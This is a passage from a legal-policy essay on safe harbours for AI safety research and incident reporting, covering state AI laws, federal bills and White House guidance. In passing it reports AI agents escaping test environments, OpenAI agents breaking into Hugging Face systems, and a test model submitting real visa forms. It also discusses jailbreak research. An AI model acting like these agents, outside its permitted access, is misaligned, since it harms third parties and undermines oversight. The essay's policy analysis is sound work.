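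This is the most encouraging evidence for privilege, because it measures pollution rather than self-reported violations. But Guerrero and Innes did not observe the audits themselves, so the claim that privilege reduced pollution through auditing is an inference. States that passed privilege laws may also have changed other policies at about the same time. And the study doesn't show whether the laws made it harder for people injured by pollution to win compensation.

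### Conditions that recur

The federal schemes differ in whom they protect and from what, but they have several conditions in common.

| | Aviation reports | Lending self-tests | EPA Audit Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets protection | Pilots, mechanics and other individuals | Lenders | Companies |
| Protection from | FAA fines and suspensions | Use of the results in federal fair lending cases | The punitive part of EPA's fines |
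| What opponents can still use | Evidence from other sources | Loan files, and the test's existence and method | Any evidence, since there is no privilege |
| Duty to fix | None | Yes, if discrimination is more likely than not | Yes, normally within 60 days |
| Main exclusions | Crimes, accidents, deliberate violations, any violation in the past five years | Tests required by law, results the lender has revealed | Serious harm, similar violations at the same site in the past three years, discoveries from monitoring required by law |

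The lending privilege protects the analysis, but opponents can still obtain the underlying facts. Many state audit laws similarly don't protect information that a company must report under other laws. Without these limits, a company could hide existing evidence by attaching it to an audit. A comparable rule for chatbots might protect a developer's simulated conversations but not its records of real ones.

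The duty to fix stops a company from using the protection to learn about a danger and carry on as before. States typically withdraw the privilege from a company that doesn't correct the violation diligently. This condition makes sense for a leaking pipe or a biased loan officer, but an AI developer might discover a behavior it didn't know how to remove. It would then lose protection for the kind of finding it had most reason to fear, unless withdrawing or restricting the model counted as a fix.

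The aviation and EPA schemes also exclude repeat offenders and set short reporting deadlines, so that people can't conceal a violation and then confess when an investigator arrives. Lenders don't have to tell the government what they found, but they must keep records of the test.

All of this works better if people expect to get caught, as with EPA's 1991 audit program for unreported chemical studies.

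Pfaff and Sanchirico think EPA could drop the requirement to disclose and instead reduce a company's fine whenever the company's own audit had helped EPA detect the violation, so that auditing would not increase the fines the company expected to pay. But EPA would have to work out how much the audit had helped, and the public would learn less from companies that found problems and fixed them quietly.

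### The cost to victims

The main objection to privilege is that it withholds evidence from people who need it. If someone falls ill after living near a factory, the factory's own audit may be the best proof of what it released. The law professor David Dana argued in 1996 that audit privileges would also weaken companies' incentives to prevent violations and fix them.

Supporters reply that without the privilege there would often be no audit, so the victim loses nothing, and that an audit can prevent harm to other people. These arguments are convincing only if the company would not have audited anyway. In the earlier economic illustration, a privilege changed the company's decision only when victims of an untested flaw had a moderate chance of recovering damages. When their chances were higher, the company tested with or without the privilege, so the privilege only made it harder for victims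 to prove their case.

Limits on the lending privilege reduce the harm to applicants who cannot see a bank's test results. The privilege covers only voluntary tests that create new information, so a rejected applicant can still obtain the loan files and have an expert analyze them. The bank must also correct what it finds, unlike a company that uses attorney privilege to keep a data breach report secret. But the applicant must prove discrimination without the test results, and may lose a case that those results would have proved.

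## Safe harbours for AI developers and outside researchers

Lawmakers and researchers have proposed several safe harbours for AI. Some protect outsiders who test a developer's models, while others protect the developer, either from regulators or from claims by people its models injure. A good safe harbour would reduce the legal risk of studying a danger and publishing the results, without reducing the legal risk of leaving a known danger unfixed.

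| Proposal | Whom it protects | From what | In return for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research safe harbour | Outsiders who test models | Account closures and lawsuits by the developer | Good-faith research and responsible disclosure |
| Texas AI law | Companies the state accuses of violating it | State penalties | Finding the violation through testing, feedback or review |
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | Companies the state accuses of violating it | State penalties | Finding and fixing the violation, and following a risk framework |
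| RISE Act (federal bill) | Developers of tools that professionals use | Lawsuits over professionals' errors | Publishing technical documents and known limitations |
| Illinois SB 3444 (bill) | Frontier developers | Liability for disasters | Publishing safety documents |
| California SB 813 (2025 version) | Certified developers | Some claims of carelessness | Passing a private certifier's checks |
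| White House reporting guidance | Companies that report cyber incidents | Action by federal agencies | Voluntary reports in good faith |

### Outside researchers

Outside researchers who test whether a chatbot encourages self-harm have to hold conversations that the developer's terms of use may forbid. The developer's software may flag their accounts, and the developer may then close them. Researchers also worry about lawsuits. A developer could sue for breach of contract, or under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorized access to computers. Getting past a model's safeguards might also violate the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, including software.

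*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers commit to two safe harbours. The legal one is a promise not to sue over good-faith research in the public interest, as long as the researcher follows established practices for disclosing security flaws. The technical one is a promise not to close researchers' accounts for doing such work. More than 350 researchers, journalists and others signed an open letter supporting the idea.

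Researchers need AI companies to promise both not to sue them and not to suspend their accounts for their research. The artist Reid Southen lost his Midjourney account after showing that the company's image generator could closely imitate stills from well-known films. A promise not to sue him would not have kept his account open.

Someone also has to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had reserved that decision for themselves. Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition of a legal safe harbour was that companies should not have "sole discretion" over it, since a company could accuse researchers of bad faith because their findings embarrassed it. For the technical safe harbour, they suggested that a university or another trusted body could vet researchers, or that developers could explain account closures and offer a fair appeal.

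Companies have given outside researchers only partial protection. Several had safe harbours for security research before 2024, but these mostly covered conventional hacking, such as breaking into a company's servers, rather than studies of biased or dangerous answers. In 2024 Anthropic invited selected researchers to look for universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a model's safeguards on many subjects, and offered up to $15,000 for one. Programs like this pay researchers to study questions the company chooses. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programs for other companies, published standard terms that a developer can adopt to authorize good-faith AI research.

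The US government has also offered limited help. Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy against prosecuting good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but companies can still sue under the same law. In October 2024 the Copyright Office declined to exempt AI research from the ban on breaking digital locks. It reasoned that researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over accounts, which an exemption would not change.

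*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a follow-up by Longpre and others, focuses on what happens after an outsider finds a flaw. It proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, programs at each developer to receive the reports, and a center to pass them to other companies whose models may have the same flaw. A trick that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others, so telling only one developer may leave most users unprotected.

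A safe harbour for outside researchers does not shield a developer from claims by people its models injure. It may increase the developer's liability, because each published study adds to what developers should have known and gives plaintiffs evidence of causation without any company having to produce it. A flaw report sent directly to the developer gives it actual knowledge of the flaw on a known date, and exposes it to punitive damages if it does nothing.

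The research safe harbour satisfies both halves of the test, which none of the developers' own safe harbours clearly does. It reduces the risk of doing research and makes it riskier to ignore the findings. This may also explain why developers have been slow to adopt it. A company that wanted to stay ignorant would prefer to have no channel for flaw reports, though a jury might treat a refusal to accept them as a deliberate attempt to avoid the truth.

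According to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), OpenAI and other developers often took weeks or months to disclose that AI agents had broken out of test environments, and sometimes did so only after independent researchers had discovered the incidents. But a safe harbour that protects researchers' accounts doesn't give them access to unreleased models or usage records, so developers' own incentives to study and disclose risks still matter.

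### Credit for finding one's own violations

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, gives a company a defense if it discovered the violation through testing, including red-teaming, or through feedback from others. The defense also covers violations found through internal review if the company substantially follows a recognized risk framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

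The defense covers very little because only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, which prohibits a short list of practices, and most of the prohibitions depend on intent. For example, a company may not develop a system in a way that intentionally aims to encourage suicide. Few companies need testing to know their own intent, although the defense might help one whose managers learn that a single team has built something unlawful.

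The company in the chatbot example never meant to encourage self-harm, so it has probably not violated the Texas law and does not need the law's defense. An injured user's family would instead sue for negligence, where that defense does not apply. The company's red-teaming results would be as useful to the family's lawyers in Texas as in any other state.

The wording also does badly on the second half of the test, because the defense depends on how the company discovered the violation and does not expressly require the company to have fixed it. A separate provision prevents the attorney general from suing a company that fixes a violation within 60 days of receiving notice. But under a literal reading of the defense, a company that found a violation by testing and did not fix it could still claim the defense, although a court might well reject that reading.

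Colorado's legislature drafted the defense in its AI Act of 2024 more carefully. The Act required developers and users of AI systems that influence decisions such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. A company had a defense if it discovered and cured the violation and also followed a recognized risk framework. This rewarded looking for discrimination but did not protect a company that found it and did not fix it. Like the Texas law, the Act left enforcement to the attorney general, so the defense did not apply to ordinary injury claims.

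The Act never took effect in that form. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions that starts in January 2027. The new law drops the general duty to prevent discrimination and instead gives companies a chance to fix violations after the attorney general complains. Companies have less reason to investigate under the new law because they can wait for a complaint and then correct the problem, whereas the old defense rewarded them for finding it first.

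State laws on data breaches better show what a defense against private lawsuits might look like. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company that followed a recognized cybersecurity framework has a defense to tort claims that its poor security led to a breach. Connecticut's more modest 2021 law rules out punitive damages for companies that followed such a framework, but victims can still seek compensation. Connecticut's protection doesn't apply if the company was grossly negligent or acted willfully.

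Connecticut's approach could suit AI research, since removing the extra damages made the company in the earlier economic illustration willing to test in a wider range of cases. A company that found a serious danger and did nothing could still owe those damages under the exception for willful conduct. But AI has no framework as settled as those for cybersecurity, and a company could closely follow a general framework without ever studying the danger that injured someone.

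### Immunity in return for documents

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. The bill concerns AI tools used by doctors, lawyers, engineers and other licensed professionals. A developer that met the bill's conditions would be immune from civil liability if a professional's use of its tool harmed a client. The professional would remain responsible for using the tool competently.

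To qualify for immunity, a developer would have to publish a model card, which describes how it trained and tested the model, and a specification of how it wants the model to behave. It could withhold trade secrets only if they had nothing to do with safety. It would also have to tell professionals about the model's known limitations and failures, and update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new failure. A developer that acted recklessly, committed fraud or knowingly misrepresented its product would lose the immunity.

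The RISE Act would improve on present law in two ways. It would make publishing much safer for a developer that already has bad results, because disclosure would protect the developer from lawsuits instead of inviting them. The bill would also take immunity away from a developer that hid a known failure.

The safe harbour's weakness is that it requires developers to list only the failures they know about. Suppose a hospital uses a model to check prescriptions, and the model sometimes approves double the safe dose for small children. If the developer had discovered this, it would have to list the problem, and doctors could then check children's prescriptions themselves. But if it had never tested children's doses, it would have nothing to list and could keep its immunity by publishing everything else required. An injured child's parents could then sue only the doctor, who might have had no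 reason to doubt the model.

Drug law has a similar arrangement that avoids this problem. In most states a drug company satisfies its duty to warn by warning the doctor rather than the patient, but it generally must warn of dangers it should have known about as well as those it knew. The RISE Act would also have professionals stand between developers and the public, but it would largely remove developers' liability for dangers they should have known about but didn't. Adding a condition that developers list what they had not tested would bring the Act closer to drug law.

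Hospitals and law firms might narrow it too. They would bear the liability that developers escaped, and they have the expertise to demand better testing before they buy. Individual doctors and small firms have much less bargaining power.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, tentatively supported the bill after his group advised Lummis's office on it. He worried that a developer could simply accept liability and keep its specifications secret, that companies might abuse the right to withhold trade secrets, and that 30 days was a long time to leave a dangerous failure undisclosed. The first worry seems the most serious, because developers with the worst results would have the most reason to opt out.

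The bill would not affect the chatbot example, because no professional stands between the company and a teenager using its product. The Trump administration also seems unlikely to support broader immunity. In September, the Treasury secretary told a House committee that AI creators should be "liable for what they build and generate" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*).

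### Publishing a plan before a disaster

An Illinois bill introduced in 2026, SB 3444, would shield developers of frontier AI models from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would not be liable if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill defines frontier models as those trained using more than $100 million worth of computing.

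OpenAI supported the bill when *Wired* reported on it in April 2026, saying it would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. The company also wanted to avoid inconsistent rules across states. Anthropic opposed the bill, saying that transparency laws should come with real accountability and comparing this one to a get-out-of-jail-free card.

The threshold produces strange results. If a developer's carelessness helped a terrorist injure 99 people, all of them could sue for negligence, but if it helped injure 100, none could. Bankruptcy already weakens liability's deterrent against the largest disasters, and the bill would remove much of what remains.

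Critics of such bills object that a company could gain immunity just by producing documents. The objection is understandable in the case of SB 3444, which would reward developers for publishing a protocol and a report but would not require an independent party to assess their tests. A developer could publish a well-written protocol that accurately describes a weak testing program. Laws such as California's SB 53 already require large developers to publish similar documents, so many developers would have to do little more to get the immunity.

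A recklessness standard also favors developers that know less, which makes the problem worse than the paperwork objection implies. Suppose two developers both publish protocols. One has never measured whether its model helps people make biological weapons. The other has tested its model, found that it helps somewhat, and released it with safeguards the developer considered adequate. If criminals used each model to kill 200 people, the first developer would probably be immune, unless its failure to test was itself reckless. The second would have to persuade a jury that it was not reckless to release the model.

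Under present law, both could be liable for negligence. SB 3444 would remove that liability, bringing the law close to the rule in the economic illustration that imposes liability only for actual knowledge, under which the company never tests. The bill would keep liability for recklessness, so a company that discovered an extreme danger and ignored it could still be liable. But it fails the first half of the test because it raises the legal risk of doing research relative to that of staying ignorant.

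If a developer's published protocol committed it to specific tests, ignoring that commitment would be good evidence of recklessness, as a supporter of the bill might argue. But developers who write their own protocols can keep them vague, and the bill would give their lawyers another reason to do so.

### Certification by private bodies

California's SB 813 was meant to answer the paperwork objection by having someone else check the developer's work. State senator Jerry McNerney introduced the bill in 2025 with support from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI. The idea resembles the "regulatory markets" that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark proposed in 2023, in which governments license private regulators and companies choose among them.

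Under the 2025 version, the attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI models. Each body would need a plan for assessing and reducing dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over a model, and for checking that developers continued to comply. Certification would be voluntary. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, a court would presume that its developer had taken reasonable care, but the plaintiff could rebut that presumption.

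Such a presumption could address Wagner's complaint that a manufacturer can't tell in advance how much testing will satisfy a jury. A developer would know which tests the certifier required and could expect some legal benefit from passing them. It would also have a reason to fix any problems the tests revealed, because it might not get the certificate otherwise.

A presumption of care might protect developers less than it appears to, because the plaintiff in a negligence case already has to prove that the developer was careless. The presumption would add to that burden only if courts demanded especially strong evidence to overcome it, or if jurors were reluctant to disagree with an official certificate. It would give no protection under strict liability.

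The advantage of a rebuttable presumption over immunity is that a plaintiff could try to overcome the presumption by proving that the developer had hidden a bad result from the certifier, or had found a danger after certification and left the model unchanged. To preserve the incentive to fix known dangers, courts would have to treat such proof as enough to rebut the presumption. They would also have to allow plaintiffs full discovery, because otherwise nobody outside the company would know what it had withheld.

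The main objection is that certifiers would depend on developers' fees, and a developer could choose whichever certifier it expected to be easiest. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave high ratings to risky mortgage securities whose issuers paid them. The attorney general could withdraw a certifier's approval, but only after noticing that its standards were too low. With few serious AI accidents to learn from, that might take years.

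Certification would also encourage developers to focus on dangers that certifiers know how to test for. A developer that already had a certificate would have little reason to investigate an unfamiliar behavior, and a troubling discovery might put the certificate at risk. Certifiers could reduce this disincentive by giving credit for new findings and allowing developers time to deal with them, as long as the developers restricted the model in the meantime.

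### Reporting incidents without penalty

The White House has been trying to get companies to report incidents after they happen, and in October 2026 its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began with a demand. Anthropic had disclosed that a model it was testing searched for the real US visa form when a practice copy failed to load. The model submitted 20 incomplete applications, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

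The task force's demand that AI companies report such incidents came with a warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The demand named no penalties, as Aydogan (2026) noted in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. At its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, in charge of designing a way for developers to report incidents.

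By its 12 November meeting, the task force had turned to incentives. It urged agencies to allow at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility for companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity flaws and incidents in good faith, according to a summary of a think-tank newsletter in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). It argued that existing cybersecurity standards might be outdated because AI had made attacks more dangerous.

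Accounts differ on whether this advice was meant to help AI developers. The newsletter describes relief for companies affected by AI-driven attacks, and the Reuters report mentions operators of critical infrastructure such as banks and energy companies. But Emergent, a company that sells AI software tools, describes the advice as relief for AI companies in *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, and says officials believed the earlier standards had a "chilling effect" on information sharing. Marchive (2026) writes in *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* that the task force encouraged agencies not to crack down on AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks.

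Attack victims are the clearest beneficiaries. A developer whose own model broke into another company's network might also qualify, depending on how each agency applied the advice. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2026) noted that Reuters had described a discussion of possible approaches, not a new rule or legal protection.

In a memo dated 7 December, the White House told agencies to spend the next 12 months encouraging companies to share information about cyber threats, including incidents they have no duty to disclose, and to propose ways of easing the liability that reporting can bring. Companies must still fix the flaws they report, according to Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat sharing*, which relies on Bloomberg's reporting.

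The duty to fix makes this safe harbour better than one that rewards reporting alone. But as with the EPA's Audit Policy, companies may mostly report minor problems unless they expect the government to discover the serious ones. The threat of unspecified consequences in October may therefore have made November's offer of leniency more effective, if companies believed the threat.

Voluntary reports could fill gaps in existing law. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, argues that current rules do not reliably get incidents reported or independently investigated. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California officials said the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting under SB 53. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent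 investigation.

However, the White House can only restrain its own agencies. An agency's promise not to fine a company that reports an incident doesn't stop an injured person from suing, and a presidential memo can't change a state's negligence law. The memo therefore doesn't protect a developer from a suit like the Raines', and the developer's report could become evidence against it.

Congress can give stronger protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from private lawsuits over certain kinds of network monitoring and over sharing technical information about cyber threats with the government or each other. Companies also keep any legal privilege over the information they share with the government. Thirty-five industry groups were asking Congress in November 2026 to renew the protections, which were due to expire on 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies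 warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*).

That law protects sharing information but not the carelessness that let an attacker in. If a hospital sends the government details of the software that hackers used against it, patients can't sue it for that, but they can still sue over the poor security that exposed their records. The law meets both halves of the test, at least for the kinds of information it covers.

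Such a law would be harder to write for research on AI risks. Details of a hacker's software are usually weak evidence of whether the victim was careless, whereas a study showing that a chatbot encourages self-harm is evidence about the product itself. A law could let the developer share the study with a regulator and other developers without being sued for sharing it or waiving any privilege. But if plaintiffs could still obtain the study from the developer, the developer would still have a reason not to do the research. If they couldn't, some injured users would lose their best evidence, a problem that privileges for environmental audits also created.
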